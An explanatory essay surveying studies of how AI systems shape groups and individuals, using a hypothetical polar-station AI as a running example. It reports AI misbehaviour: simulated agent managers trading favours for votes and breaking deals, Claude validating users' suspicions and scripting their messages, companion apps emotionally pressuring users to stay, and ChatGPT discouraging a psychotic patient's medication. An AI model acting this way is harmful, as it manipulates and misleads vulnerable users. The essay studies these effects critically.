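Confinement could make people harder to persuade, too. The participants in these studies had agreed to talk, whereas a technician who can't escape the AI's opinions may come to resent them. The crew also know enough about some subjects to object. The plumber can inspect a boiler himself, but not the budget of a research programme on another continent.

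Trust may matter as much as knowledge. Across their four experiments, Costello and colleagues found that people who trusted AI more were easier to persuade in either direction, while frequent users of AI were harder to persuade. A winter at the station would make everyone a frequent user, but it might also make them trust the AI more if it kept them warm and fed. The experiments can't show which effect would be stronger.

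## Experiments in which AI agents are members of the group

An AI that runs a community could also add AI agents to it as members. At the polar station, it might have several agents post on the crew's message board, each under its own name. Researchers have begun to study mixed groups in which AI agents take part on the same terms as people, without setting the rules or having a position to argue for.

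### Agreeing on what to call a shape

In *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) had groups of 24 describe the same picture for 40 rounds. The picture was a tangram, an abstract figure made of seven flat pieces, which one person might see as a rabbit and another as a dancer. In each round, software paired the members at random, and each wrote one English sentence about the picture. Partners then saw each other's sentences and a score for how similar the two were in meaning. People earned up to 2 yuan for a close match and lost up to 1 yuan for a poor one. They knew that a partner might be an AI, but not how many AI agents were in the group.

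The agents were copies of one language model, Qwen2.5-VL-32B. The researchers measured consensus as the average similarity between members' sentences in the last round, on a scale where 1 means identical.

| Share of agents | People | Agents | Final consensus | Compared with people alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24 | 0 | 0.695 | |
| 12.5% | 21 | 3 | 0.751 | 8.0% higher |
| 33.3% | 16 | 8 | 0.534 | 23.1% lower |
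| 50% | 12 | 12 | 0.594 | 14.5% lower |
| 75% | 6 | 18 | 0.725 | 4.3% higher |

Consensus recovered in the last group, but the group settled on the agents' way of describing the shapes. With three agents, the lasting vocabulary included "rabbit" and "sit". With eighteen, it was mostly words like "triangle", "square" and "asymmetrical". The average score for how far a description likened the shape to something real fell from 0.80 to 0.05, on a scale from 0 to 1.

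Part of the recovery is arithmetic. A group of 24 contains 276 pairs. With eighteen agents, 153 of those pairs consisted of two agents and only 15 of two people, so the average would be fairly high even if the agents agreed only with one another. But in every group where at least a third of the members were agents, the people's sentences also moved towards the agents' opening descriptions, and they moved further than the agents' sentences moved towards the people's descriptions.

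### Why the agents' wording spread

The agents' sentences were similar from the start, because copies of one model tend to describe a picture in similar ways. People's sentences varied more at first, and people then changed them more than the agents did. Someone who met several human partners in a row might read a different idea each time, but would read much the same sentence from one agent after another.

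The odds of meeting an agent help explain the differences between the groups. With three agents, a person's next partner was an agent 13 percent of the time, so people had little to gain from copying the agents, which mostly met people and adapted to their wording. With eighteen agents, the odds rose to 78 percent, and copying the agents was the surest way to earn money. With eight or twelve, neither side's wording was clearly more likely to earn money.

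Chen and colleagues report that when agents made up a third of the group, they contributed 60.7 percent of the final words. This figure is an average across the words that lasted. For each one, the researchers counted how often agents and people used it soon after it first appeared, and adjusted for the number of each. A score of 50 percent would mean equal use per head, so 60.7 percent means that the average agent used these words early on about one and a half times as often as the average person. Because there were twice as many people, agents would account for roughly 44 percent of the early uses if every word had the average score.

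The agents had less influence on ideas than on words. The researchers sorted descriptions with similar meanings into sets and scored the origin of each set in the same way. When agents made up a third of the members, the score works out at about 36 percent, so people still contributed more per head. When agents made up three quarters, it reached 100 percent.

The researchers changed the agents in three more groups, each with sixteen people and eight agents. When they told the agents to stick to their own wording, consensus ended 9.6 percent lower than with ordinary agents, but the ratio of the agents' score for ideas to their score for words rose from 0.60 to 1.30. When they told the agents to imitate their partners, the ratio fell to 0.34 and the change in consensus could have been due to chance. With a smaller model, which was worse at keeping its wording steady, consensus rose back to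 0.725 and the ratio was 0.46.

Stubborn agents can therefore shape a group's ideas while making it harder for the group to agree. Chen and colleagues conclude that agents have the most influence if they adapt early and hold firm later. This is plausible, but they didn't test agents instructed to do this.

### Resistance and conformity

After the game, people reviewed nine of their rounds, guessed whether each partner was an AI, and rated how willing they would be to adopt the partner's sentence. They were about half a point less willing, on a five-point scale, when they thought the partner was an AI, and more willing when the sentence was close to the group's average.

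In the groups with fewer agents, people preferred sentences from partners they believed were human. In the group with eighteen agents, this preference reversed, although people there agreed less with the final description than people in the group with three agents did. They seem to have accepted wording they didn't much like.

Chen and colleagues describe this as people first resisting pressure to conform and then gradually yielding to it. The evidence for that order is weak, because it comes from comparing different groups rather than the same people early and late in a game, and the reversal depends on the answers of six people.

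A more basic weakness is that each condition seems to have had only one group. The numbers of people in the eight conditions add up to 127, the number the researchers recruited. A catchy phrase in the third round can spread through a whole group, so two groups of people with no agents might also differ widely. The significance tests can't rule this out as the cause of the differences between conditions, because they compare the members of single groups. Shirado and Christakis, by contrast, ran eight groups for each version of their bots.

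The rise, fall and recovery of consensus is therefore best treated as a hypothesis to retest. The findings that agents start out more alike and change less are firmer because they draw on several groups, but they still come from one picture and one family of models. The participants were also recruited from Chinese universities and wrote in English, probably a second language for most of them, which may have made them more inclined to copy an agent's fluent sentences.

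### From a shared description to a shared belief

Nobody in this game had to give up a conviction, because the shape had no correct description and people earned money by matching descriptions. Someone could write "triangle" to earn 2 yuan and still see a rabbit. Similarly, the plumber might start calling the AI's plan "the upgrade" because everyone else does, and still vote against it.

*Multi-Agent Consensus as a Cognitive Bias Trigger in Human-AI Interaction* (Lee and Lee, 2026) came closer to measuring belief. In the experiment, 127 people each chatted with three AI agents about a factual claim and a question of values. On the factual claim, opinions moved fastest and furthest when all three agents opposed the person from the start. When the agents switched to opposing the person one at a time, confidence rose later but kept rising, perhaps because each switch looked like new evidence.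 Opinions on values moved less, and their movement was less consistent.

Some people became suspicious when the agents sounded repetitive or scripted, inferred that the agents were working together, and held their original view more firmly. A staged majority on the station's message board might therefore change the crew's beliefs about the fuel supply more easily than their views on how to share it fairly, and it could strengthen their original views if the posts sounded too alike.

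Answers to moral questions can shift too, at least temporarily. Venerina, Koch and colleagues (2026), in *A phenomenon of AI-conformity*, gave 165 people dilemmas such as whether to sacrifice one life to save several. Some participants were on a video call with six actors who all gave the same unpopular answers. Others heard a synthetic voice that they believed was an AI, though a researcher was playing recordings. When the voice gave a sentence or two of reasons, it influenced answers about as much as the six actors did. It had less influence when it gave only an answer.

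The size of this effect is uncertain, because the published account of the scoring is confusing. The reference point is the answers of people under no influence, yet closeness to it counts as a sign of conformity. Participants also answered aloud straight after hearing the voice or the actors, so some may have agreed without changing their minds. Venerina and colleagues don't report whether anyone still held the view the next day.

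These experiments were even further from measuring loyalty. An agent could introduce the words the crew uses, and even change their minds about a pump, without anyone taking its side in a quarrel.

### What the label "AI" changes

*Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human–AI Cooperation* (Mutzner, Yasseri and Rauhut, 2026) tested whether people cooperate less when they think one group member is an AI. Three people and a simple program each received 100 tokens a round and chose how many to put into a shared fund, which grew by half and was divided equally. Some groups believed the fourth player was a person, and others that it was an AI.

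The label made no detectable difference among the 236 people. Average contributions in the two conditions differed by less than one token, and the researchers could rule out a gap of more than five. That margin may be somewhat too narrow, because the researchers treated participants as independent even though up to three of them shared a group.

People saw only the group's total, so they couldn't tell what the supposed AI had done. Whether the program gave everything or nothing also made no clear difference. Mutzner and colleagues therefore limit their conclusion to settings where individual contributions are hidden, and suggest that having a human majority may have helped.

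The label mattered much more when people bargained directly with one another. In *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining* (Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri, 2026), groups of three divided 12 points in each of ten rounds, and any two players could make a deal without the third. All 2,234 players were human, but the screen labelled some of them as AI. Players didn't know their own label.

In groups with both labels, players whom the others saw labelled as AI earned 72.5 pence a round, about 18 percent less than the 87.9 pence earned by those labelled human. The others left players labelled AI out of deals slightly more often, but most of the gap came from the worse terms they got when included. They earned less even in deals that all three players accepted. The gap was nearly twice as large in groups with a human majority as in groups with an AI majority.

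Telling some players that the AI was acting on a person's behalf made little difference to the gap. If some of the station's residents sent AI agents to bargain over night shifts, they might get worse shifts than residents who bargained in person.

The two experiments differ in many ways, so hidden contributions may not fully explain the contrasting results. But Godazgar and colleagues show that a label alone can lower what someone gets from a group. A station AI that carried all the messages could falsely label one technician's as machine-written, and her colleagues might then offer her less.

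### Groups made only of AI agents

Researchers have also given AI agents ranks and had them interact. An early example, *I Want to Break Free!* (Campedelli, Penzo and colleagues, 2024), was modeled on the Stanford prison experiment. One agent played a guard and another played a prisoner who wanted either to get an extra hour in the yard or to escape. The researchers ran 2,000 conversations using five language models, but two failed at the role-play so often that the researchers left them out of the analysis.

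The guard's assigned personality had the largest effect on abusive language. The share of toxic messages in a conversation was about 25 percentage points higher when the guard was told to be abusive than when it had no assigned personality, and about 12 points lower when it was told to be respectful. Some abuse appeared even when neither agent had an assigned personality. That abuse may come more from the models' training text, which probably included many stories of cruel guards, than from power.

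In *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker*, Seyedin, Yun and colleagues (2026) studied a more elaborate hierarchy. Five agents contributed to a shared fund, and one of them, the manager, could see what each had given and could fine or reward the others. In most versions the agents elected a manager every five rounds, after speeches and private messages.

Some models behaved very differently when they had a manager. Groups of Grok agents, for example, contributed in 16 percent of cases without a manager or messages, and in all cases with both. Agents from two of the six models privately offered favours for votes when the manager's job was unpaid, compared with agents from five when it was salaried. The agents kept only 18 percent of the deals that the researchers could trace to the end.

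Secrecy had a smaller effect. When the agents could no longer see who had punished whom, three models that had kept all their promises began to break 2 to 4 percent of them. A fourth broke about 21 percent either way.

Sitting managers nearly always won re-election. In groups of identical models, none lost in 27 elections, and in mixed groups only 4 lost in 48. Seyedin and colleagues see this as a failure of democracy, but the agents may have had little reason to replace their managers. The mixed groups were already contributing in at least 99 percent of cases, and a group of identical models could only replace its manager with another copy of the same model.

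All these figures are rough. The researchers ran each version of the game two to five times and do not report how much the results varied. They also have not checked whether people would sort the private messages the way the software did. Some of the messages it counted as deals only proposed that two agents contribute the same amount.

The simulations show that an agent's conduct can depend on its role, its pay and who is watching. An inspector who tested the station AI only as an adviser could miss how it would behave as a manager, especially one that could penalise people in secret.

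### Why simulated followers are not evidence about people

An agent playing a prisoner isn't confined, and losing tokens doesn't make an agent cold or hungry. Agents have no friends from before the game, and their goals come from their instructions. The prisoners in the BBC study came to see themselves as a group over days of living together, and then began to resist. Two agents in a short text exchange don't go through a similar process.

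Telling the agents that the other players were human, or showing them which model each player was, hardly changed how often they cooperated. Seyedin and colleagues contrast this with experiments on people, in which group identity reliably affects cooperation. The difference suggests that these agents are a poor stand-in for a human crew in studies of loyalty.

Campedelli and colleagues say that reproducing human behaviour was outside the scope of their study. Seyedin and colleagues suggest that the patterns they found may carry over to teams of people and AI, because the agents behaved much the same whatever they believed about the other players. This similarity would support a prediction about the AI members of such a team, but it is no reason to expect that human members would keep re-electing an AI manager, or obey one.

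## Records of chatbot use and case reports of dependence

Unlike simulated agents, people who use chatbots at home have friends, jobs and worries, and many keep using them for months. Chatbot companies can count patterns across millions of conversations, but they rarely learn what happened to the users afterwards. Doctors see what happened to particular patients, but they can't tell from a few cases how common such outcomes are.

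### How often people hand over their judgment

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed about 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant, from one week in December 2025. Anthropic was studying its own product. The researchers count a person as disempowered if their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgments don't reflect their own values, or their actions go against those values. Transcripts rarely show any of this, so the study mostly measured whether a conversation had the potential to lead to disempowerment.

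A small version of Claude first filtered out conversations that had little to do with the question, such as purely technical ones. A larger version rated the remaining 110,233 on a scale from "none" to "severe". If the plumber once asked a chatbot whether he had been rude to the doctor, his conversation would probably get a mild rating for value judgments. It would get a severe rating if he said he trusted only the chatbot's ethical guidance. The software then grouped similar conversations and summarized them, using illustrative rather than verbatim quotations, so the researchers could look for patterns without reading anyone's messages.

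According to Anthropic, about 1 in 1,300 conversations had severe potential to distort a user's beliefs, 1 in 2,100 to distort their value judgments, and 1 in 6,000 to distort their actions. Between 1 in 50 and 1 in 70 had mild potential for distortion. About 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind, compared with less than 1 percent of those about software.

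These ratings are rough. When the researchers compared the larger model's ratings with a person's ratings of 50 conversations, the two matched exactly 74 percent of the time and were within one level of each other 96 percent of the time. The second figure is weaker evidence of accuracy than it seems, because a model that always answered "mild" would be within one level of every rating except "severe". Small error rates also matter because severe conversations are rare. The rate for beliefs implies about 1,140 of them, but if the model wrongly rated just 1 in 200 of the conversations it examined as severe, about 550 of the 1,140 would be mistakes. A check on 50 conversations could easily miss an error rate that low. The study also missed some cases, since the first step discarded about 12 percent of moderate and severe conversations in a separate test.

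The rates are also per conversation, not per person. Sharma and colleagues looked at each conversation separately, so they couldn't tell whether severe distortion of beliefs was spread fairly evenly across users or concentrated in a small group. If it were spread evenly at 1 in 1,300 conversations, about a quarter of people who talk to Claude once a day would have at least one such conversation within a year. If a small group accounted for nearly all of these conversations, most people would never have one.

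The researchers found some signs of actual harm. In 0.048 percent of conversations, users appeared to have adopted a false belief, and some had ended relationships or confronted supposed conspirators because of it. In 0.018 percent, users appeared to have acted against their own values, such as by sending a message Claude had drafted and later regretting it. These figures are probably too low, because someone who regrets taking a chatbot's advice may never return to the conversation to say so.

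### What people asked for

Claude sometimes distorted users' beliefs by agreeing too readily with what they already suspected, or by sounding certain about things nobody could know. It rarely did so by inventing facts. The most common subject was what other people were thinking or feeling, so these replies could affect users' loyalties as well as their beliefs. In some conversations, Claude diagnosed people it had heard about only from the user, with claims such as "he is clearly a narcissist".

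In conversations about values, Claude called users' partners "toxic" or "manipulative" and told users what they deserved. In conversations about actions, it wrote complete messages for users to send to partners and relatives. Some users asked for the next line 50 or 100 times in one conversation, and Claude told them how many hours to wait before replying.

Anthropic emphasises that users weren't passively manipulated, because they asked for these answers and usually accepted them. That is an important difference from the experiments in which an assistant secretly promoted a harmful option. But the study's definitions make this result likely. A conversation counts as severe for values or actions when the user hands over judgments or decisions, so the ratings would tend to miss a chatbot that steered someone who hadn't asked for direction. Asking for advice also doesn't mean agreeing to bad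 advice, and the plumber who asks whether the doctor dislikes him probably wants the truth.

### Treating an AI as a superior

Sharma and colleagues use the term authority projection for conversations in which people treat the AI as an authority whose judgment ranks above their own. In severe cases, users called it "Master" or "guru", asked its permission for everyday decisions and said they submitted to its wisdom. Anthropic puts the rate of severe cases at about 1 in 3,900 conversations.

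That rate may be too high, because the software flagged some conversations by mistake. In conversations rated moderate or severe, users most often treated Claude as an expert or mentor. The mistakes were in the second most common group, where users made Claude call *them* "Master", the reverse of what the researchers were looking for. Other conversations involved role-play, and someone who submits to an AI in a story may not defer to it when choosing a job. Sharma and colleagues also point out that deference isn't harmful in itself, since patients reasonably defer to doctors.

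Even so, conversations with more authority projection were more likely to show potential for disempowerment, and that potential was more likely to have led to apparent harm. This doesn't prove that deference caused the harm, because distressed people may be more likely both to defer and to make decisions they regret. The same model also rated deference and harm from the same transcript.

These users created a hierarchy with themselves at the bottom, even though Claude had no power over their homes or jobs. A resident of the polar station who asked the AI for permission to turn up her heater would only be recognising that it controls the heating. It would be more worrying if she also began asking it whether to forgive the cook, because running the boilers well doesn't qualify the AI to judge that.

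### Why approval is a poor safeguard

Users can rate a conversation with Claude thumbs up or thumbs down. In a separate set of more than 500,000 rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment got a higher share of thumbs up than average, whether the potential concerned beliefs, values or actions. The share was below average when users seemed to have acted against their values, often judging by their own statements of regret. When users had adopted false beliefs, it was still above average, presumably because they still thought the beliefs were true.

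A company that trained a chatbot directly on such ratings could therefore encourage the problem, as the experiments with simulated users suggested. Sharma and colleagues tested a scoring model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They had Claude write 32 replies to each of 360 prompts designed to invite disempowering answers. Picking the replies that scored best did not much change how common such answers were.

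Flagged conversations also made up a growing share of rated conversations between late 2024 and late 2025, and the share rose sharply around June 2025. Anthropic had released two new models shortly before, but the increase continued over several months, so the releases probably don't fully explain it. A shift towards personal topics doesn't fully explain it either, because the rates also rose within the riskiest topics. Users may have become more willing to confide in Claude, or different people may have started leaving ratings.

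Better software could produce such a rise even if the number of troubling conversations stayed the same. Suppose 1,000 rated conversations include 50 flagged ones and 500 complaints about basic errors. If improvements halve the complaints, the total falls to 750, and the flagged share rises from 5 percent to almost 7 percent.

The results call for some caution because Anthropic had an interest in them and outsiders can't inspect the conversations. But the company published findings unfavorable to its product, and the researchers released their rating instructions so that other developers could run the same test.

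### Apps that resist a goodbye

Companion apps offer users an AI friend or partner, and most of them earn more when people stay longer. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) tested how six of these apps respond when a user tries to leave. In 200 conversations with each app, a language model playing the user exchanged four messages with the companion, said goodbye, and recorded the reply.

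In five of the apps, 37 percent of the replies put emotional pressure on the user to stay. The rate ranged from 13.5 percent for Chai to 59 percent for PolyBuzz. Some companions complained that the user was leaving too soon, said they would suffer, or described physically holding the user back. The sixth app, a wellness service called Flourish, never pressured users to stay.

The test can't show that the companies planned these replies. Several of the apps let users create characters, and the researchers picked popular ones at random, so some possessive replies may have come from characters that users wrote to be possessive. A company could still be at fault if it left such characters in place because they keep people talking.

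To test whether the pressure works, De Freitas and colleagues had 1,161 adults chat with an AI companion for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. When the companion replied with a polite farewell, people stayed for 16 seconds on average and sent 0.2 more messages. When it replied, "But before you go, I want to say one more thing," they stayed for 98 seconds and sent 3.6 more messages. They stayed for 42 seconds after "I exist solely for you, remember? Please don't leave, I need you!" and for 63 seconds after a reply in which the companion grabbed the user's arm.

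People stayed for reasons other than enjoyment. The promise of one more thing made them curious, while the other replies made some of them angry enough to answer back. Many were being polite. One person whose companion had role-played grabbing them by the arm offered to talk again after eight that evening. Users repeated that they wanted to leave in about three quarters of the 250 conversations the researchers examined that continued after the goodbye.

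The effect didn't depend on an established relationship. In a second experiment, the promise of one more thing worked as well after 5 minutes of conversation as after 15. In a third, people read a short exchange and rated on a 100-point scale how likely they would be to stop using the app. The average was 46 after a neutral farewell, 74 after the arm-grabbing reply and 43 after the promise of one more thing. The promise was the most effective tactic, and it also carried the least risk of losing the company customers.

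An extra minute or so is a small effect, and the researchers had told participants when to say goodbye, so some may not have minded staying. The experiments also can't show whether repeated pressure makes a lonely person dependent over months. But participants could end these conversations at any time by pressing a button. An AI that ran the station's doors and heating could use those controls in response to a goodbye, and the crew would still have to deal with it the next day.

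### Loyalty to a particular system

Some users become attached to one system and don't want a replacement. De Freitas and colleagues note that users reported something like grief when the companion app Replika removed its erotic role-play. In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in ChatGPT. Many users protested, and OpenAI soon made the older model available again to paying customers. People who complain in public aren't a representative sample, and some may have missed the old model's writing more than its companionship.

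Anthropic found severe attachment in about 1 in 1,200 conversations with Claude. Sharma and colleagues describe a group of users who tried to preserve "their" AI from one conversation to the next; one illustrative quotation reads "I must save him". The users kept shared journals, wrote memory documents for the AI and agreed on ways to check its identity. Some planned to move it to another company's service.

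This kind of loyalty can compete with loyalty to people. Some users told Claude that it understood them better than their partner did, or that they no longer believed in romance with humans. It is unclear how often Claude had taken another person's place. Among people who relied on Claude heavily, about a quarter seemed to have no working support from other people, and they may have turned to Claude for that reason. Most of the rest had some support but felt something was missing.

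Attachment also makes it harder to stop using the AI, and a second radio or a hand-operated valve can't fix that. If the station leader wanted to switch the AI off in August, some of the crew might object because they would miss it. They would be defending the AI even though it hadn't asked them to, and the decision could divide the crew.

### Clinical cases of delusion

Doctors have begun to publish accounts of patients whose delusions developed or grew during heavy chatbot use. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) describes a man in his thirties with no psychiatric history. He had taken a large amount of psilocybin, with ketamine, cocaine and alcohol, and then slept about five hours over six nights. He believed that his brain had been rewired and perfected, and spent long periods discussing this with ChatGPT (GPT-4o).

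He gave his doctors a transcript in which the chatbot told him to get enough sleep and not to leave his job without a plan, but mostly encouraged him. "Your brain isn't fried," it told him. "It's finally unboxed." When he asked why he was in hospital, it said that people who didn't know about his inner awakening could mistake it for mania. It also discouraged him from taking olanzapine, the antipsychotic the hospital had prescribed, and he initially refused it, citing a chatbot's advice.

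The hospital detained him, treated him and restricted his use of chatbots, and he recovered over several weeks. His recovery can't show how much the chatbot contributed to his illness, because he also slept, stopped taking drugs and took olanzapine for part of that time. Shah and Morrin think the drugs he had been taking were more likely than the chatbot to have caused the illness.

The case is better evidence about trust. The man later wrote that he had come to trust AI because it had served him reliably at home and at work for years. During the episode he began to ignore his family, friends and doctors. He wrote his account after staff had taught him about the limits of AI advice, which may have influenced his memory of it. But his explanation is plausible, and the station's crew might come to trust their AI in the same way.

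Other cases are just as hard to interpret. *Digital Echo Chambers* (Aquilina, 2026) describes a 13-year-old girl who had exchanged thousands of messages with a chatbot over three months. The chatbot told her that a romantic interest returned her feelings and suggested that she had supernatural powers. When she reached hospital, she was hearing voices, but she also had a fever and fluctuating confusion, which can be signs of a physical illness. *Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure* (Palaniyappan and Krishnadas, 2026) describes a 19-year-old man who already believed that online media were sending him coded messages when he started spending most evenings with an AI. His treatment had also begun by then, so the AI might have prolonged his illness but is unlikely to have started it.

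*Characterizing the spiral*, an overview of this research, describes four roles a chatbot can play in such cases. It can set off a delusion, amplify one that already exists, help to write its story, or become its subject. The chatbot played at least two of these roles for the man who had taken psilocybin, since it elaborated on his beliefs and he thought his brain had a special link with AI.

### How common such cases are

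*Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting* is a rare attempt to count cases of AI psychosis. The researchers searched the records of 215,712 people receiving mental health care and classed 28 of them, or 0.013 percent, as cases. Another 28 had psychotic beliefs involving AI but didn't meet the researchers' criteria. The count depends on staff having asked about chatbots and written down the answer, so it may be too low. It also doesn't prove that chatbots caused any of the cases.

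Shah and Morrin cite OpenAI's estimate that 0.07 percent of ChatGPT's weekly users, or about 560,000 people, show signs of psychosis or mania. This is compatible with the hospital figure because the two count different things. OpenAI used software to search people's messages for signs of illness, whatever the cause, and people who are already ill use ChatGPT too. No independent reviewers have checked the estimate.

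Sceptics doubt that AI psychosis is a new illness. Carlbring and Andersson (2025), in *AI psychosis is not a new threat*, point out that people with psychosis have long built books, films and new technologies into their delusions. A patient whose delusions involve ChatGPT today might have had delusions about television in an earlier decade. But a chatbot, unlike a television programme, can answer a patient's own questions or tell him to refuse his medicine, and Carlbring and Andersson accept that its tendency to agree may reinforce psychotic thinking.

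There is too little evidence to settle the dispute. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* found seven articles on AI psychosis. Six were conceptual, and the seventh tested chatbots with simulated users.

### How a belief could grow between a person and a chatbot

In *Playing with the dials of belief*, Morrin, Nicholls and colleagues (2026) offer one explanation for both severe delusions and smaller changes of mind. They treat a chatbot's statements as testimony, like a report from another person. The more weight someone gives this testimony relative to what they already think, the further their belief moves. They suggest that a chatbot's design can change that weight.

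Suppose the cook thinks there is a 20 percent chance that the doctor dislikes him, and the AI talks as if the chance were 80 percent. If he gives his own view three times as much weight as the AI's, a weighted average puts his new estimate at 35 percent. If he trusts the AI more and gives the two views equal weight, his estimate rises to 50 percent, even though the AI has said the same thing.

Memory could give what the AI says more weight by making it seem to know him. It could also let the AI bring up in June a complaint he made in March, which might then feel like new evidence. A warm manner could make the AI seem dependable. Its agreement could seem like a second opinion and make him surer of what he already believed. Morrin and colleagues expect the opposite effect from a chatbot that challenges people and admits uncertainty.

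They present these effects as hypotheses, and the evidence is uneven. On the effect of agreement, they cite experiments in which short conversations with a flattering chatbot made people's political views more extreme and more certain. Participants also tended to see the flattering chatbot as unbiased. It is less clear how much memory or warmth adds over months of ordinary use.

On this account, the user and the chatbot can build a delusion together. The user offers a suspicion, the chatbot repeats it with more confidence and detail, and the user takes the reply as confirmation and goes further. Morrin and colleagues compare this to *folie à deux*, a rare condition in which one person comes to share another's delusion. Sharma and colleagues found a similar pattern in their records, where most conversations that could distort beliefs became more extreme as they went on. Conversations about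 values mostly didn't, perhaps because someone asking who was right in a quarrel just wants a verdict.

Heavy chatbot use could also be an early symptom of illness rather than a cause, because people who are becoming ill may turn to a chatbot for reassurance. Morrin and colleagues think that in most cases the chatbot helps to trigger or prolong a change in belief but isn't its only cause. They suggest that doctors record whether a patient's conviction weakens during a break from the chatbot, and that researchers treat each major change to a chatbot's settings as a natural experiment and compare users' language before and after it.

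Nearly all of these records and cases concern one person and one chatbot. If everyone in a group confided in the same agreeable AI, it could confirm their suspicions of each other. It might tell the cook that the doctor looks down on him and tell the doctor that the cook is hostile, which would make them less willing to compare what it had told them.

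## Workplaces managed by software

Software that manages workers can often cut their pay. A chatbot can't, though it can turn the cook against the doctor. *Algorithmic management in the workplace* (Milanez, Lemmens and Ruggiu, 2025) defines algorithmic management as the use of software, with or without AI, to automate some or all of a human manager's traditional tasks. On delivery and ride platforms, the software can assign jobs, set pay, score performance and lock a worker out of the app. For people who need the income and can't easily earn it elsewhere, these platforms are the closest thing in wide use to the station AI.

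### From job offer to deactivation

Suppose a delivery app offers a courier $7 for a 20-minute trip. (The figures in this example are invented.) That works out to $21 an hour, but if she also spends ten minutes waiting at the restaurant and ten waiting for her next offer, she earns $10.50 an hour before fuel. She doesn't know how the software set the price or why it offered her the trip. In *The Gig Trap*, Human Rights Watch (2025) examined seven large platforms in the United States, including Uber, DoorDash and Amazon Flex, and found that six use opaque rules to assign jobs and set pay.

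She can decline the offer, but the app counts how often she does. Suppose it restricts anyone who accepts fewer than 80 percent of their last 50 offers, so that she can decline only ten. If 20 of the 50 would lose her money, she has to take at least ten of those to keep full access. As with the heated bedrooms, whether this rule is a threat or part of an offer depends on the baseline.

The app also collects information while she works. According to *The Algorithmic-Human Manager* (2026), a study of gig work in India, platforms base decisions on information including customer ratings, complaints, acceptance rates, travel efficiency and how consistently workers log in and out. The study also describes platforms that track workers' locations when the app is off, check which rival apps they use, and record their calls.

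After each delivery, the customer can rate the courier out of five. If 90 of her last 100 customers gave her a five and the other ten gave her a one, her average is 4.6. Some of those ten may have been angry about a slow restaurant, but the average doesn't include their reasons.

If her numbers fall too far, the platform may deactivate her account. *FareShare* (2025) describes deactivation as blocking a driver's ability to work online, and reports that drivers have faced restrictions over acceptance rates, ratings and alleged policy breaches. For a driver who lives on the income, losing the account is much like being fired, even if the company calls her an independent contractor.

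The courier takes a bad job to protect her acceptance rate and apologises to a rude customer to protect her rating. Nobody has to order her to do either, and the company can truthfully say she was free to refuse both.

### Rank among people who rarely meet

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, lists 15 uses of algorithmic management, including allocating work, punishing poor performance and keeping a performance leaderboard. Together, these uses can create a hierarchy among workers who have never spoken to one another.

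Suppose an app gives couriers with an average rating of at least 4.90 first choice of jobs. Two equally good couriers have averages of 4.91 and 4.89. The first gets short trips from fast restaurants, so her customers are happy and her average rises. The second gets the jobs that others turned down, so he arrives late more often and his average falls. After a few months the gap between their ratings is large, mostly because of the jobs they got. Customers and other couriers could easily mistake it for a difference in skill.

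The higher-ranked courier has no authority over the other one, just as the well-connected players in the network cooperation game had no titles. But she has better pay and a reason to defend the system, while he may blame himself.

Couriers who work alone also have few chances to find out whether the ranking is fair. *OpenCourier* (2025) cites research suggesting that automation can isolate workers from one another and weaken their bargaining power. At the polar station, sixteen people who ate together would soon notice if the plumber's low score came from having the worst boilers to repair.

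### What surveys and interviews have found

Milanez and colleagues drew on a survey of more than 6,000 mid-level managers in France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Spain and the United States (the number is from TUAC's *New OECD report on algorithmic management reveals urgent need for worker protections*, 2025). According to the OECD's summary, algorithmic management was already widespread in most of these countries, but tools that evaluate workers were very common only in the United States. Managers thought the software improved their decisions, though some worried that it was unclear who was accountable for those decisions.

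The survey is good evidence that the software has spread well beyond delivery apps. It is weaker evidence about the software's effects, because the respondents were managers who use it. TUAC, which represents trade unions at the OECD, concluded from the same survey that workers lack adequate protection. Both readings can be true, because a manager can make better decisions for the firm while the people affected have no way to challenge them.

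Workers' accounts are more critical. *Algorithmic Management and the Future of Human Work* (2025), a review, finds that some workers appreciate the apparent objectivity of such systems, but many report less control and growing uncertainty about what performance is expected of them. The review also discusses a 2016 ethnographic analysis of Uber by Alex Rosenblat and Luke Stark, who argued that the company's control of information about prices, ratings and performance strengthened its authority over drivers. Drivers chose when to drive, but Uber knew far more than they did about what those choices would earn them.

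*When Algorithms Manage Humans* (2025) found that Indian gig workers performed worst under moderate software control and better when control was either light or strict. The study used double machine learning, a statistical method that tries to remove the influence of other measured differences between workers. The researchers think workers under moderate control face rules they can neither ignore nor understand. They recommend either leaving people room to use their judgment or combining strict control with clear rules, stable measures, regular feedback and a way to appeal.

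If this is right, a system could control people tightly and still get good work from them, as long as they understood the system. That fits the shared-fund experiment, where players preferred a simple rule with an explanation to a planner that learned its own policy. But the Indian study wasn't an experiment, so it can't rule out unmeasured differences between workers. Perhaps those who were already doing well found strict rules easier to follow. Good performance also doesn't show that workers accept the control, because they may work hard for fear of losing access.

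Unequal allocation may also strain relations between workers, as it did between the Tetris players. A courier who gets fewer jobs every week might react more strongly than the players did, or might never learn who got the other jobs.

### The employers' case and the workers' complaints

The employers' best argument is that human managers can be worse. A dispatcher may give the good routes to his friends, while software can apply the same rule to everyone. Milanez and colleagues accept that algorithmic management could make firms more productive and managers' decisions more consistent and objective. Some monitoring also has a plausible purpose. *The Algorithmic-Human Manager* reports that some workers let other people use their accounts, and customers have good reason to want the person the platform approved to be the one who comes to their door.

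Workers mostly complain that they can't see or challenge the rules. Applying rules consistently doesn't resolve this complaint, because software can apply a bad rule to everyone. If the courier's app counts restaurant delays against her, it will do the same to thousands of others, whereas a biased dispatcher can only mistreat the people he supervises.

Companies also point to flexible hours, which do help someone who has to collect a child from school. But the hours are flexible mainly for workers who can afford to turn down work. Human Rights Watch found that the platforms often pay less than the local minimum wage, and a worker who needs a fixed sum by Friday can't freely choose to stop on Thursday. *OpenCourier* adds that surge pricing, which raises pay when demand is high, encourages people to work longer even at some risk to their health.

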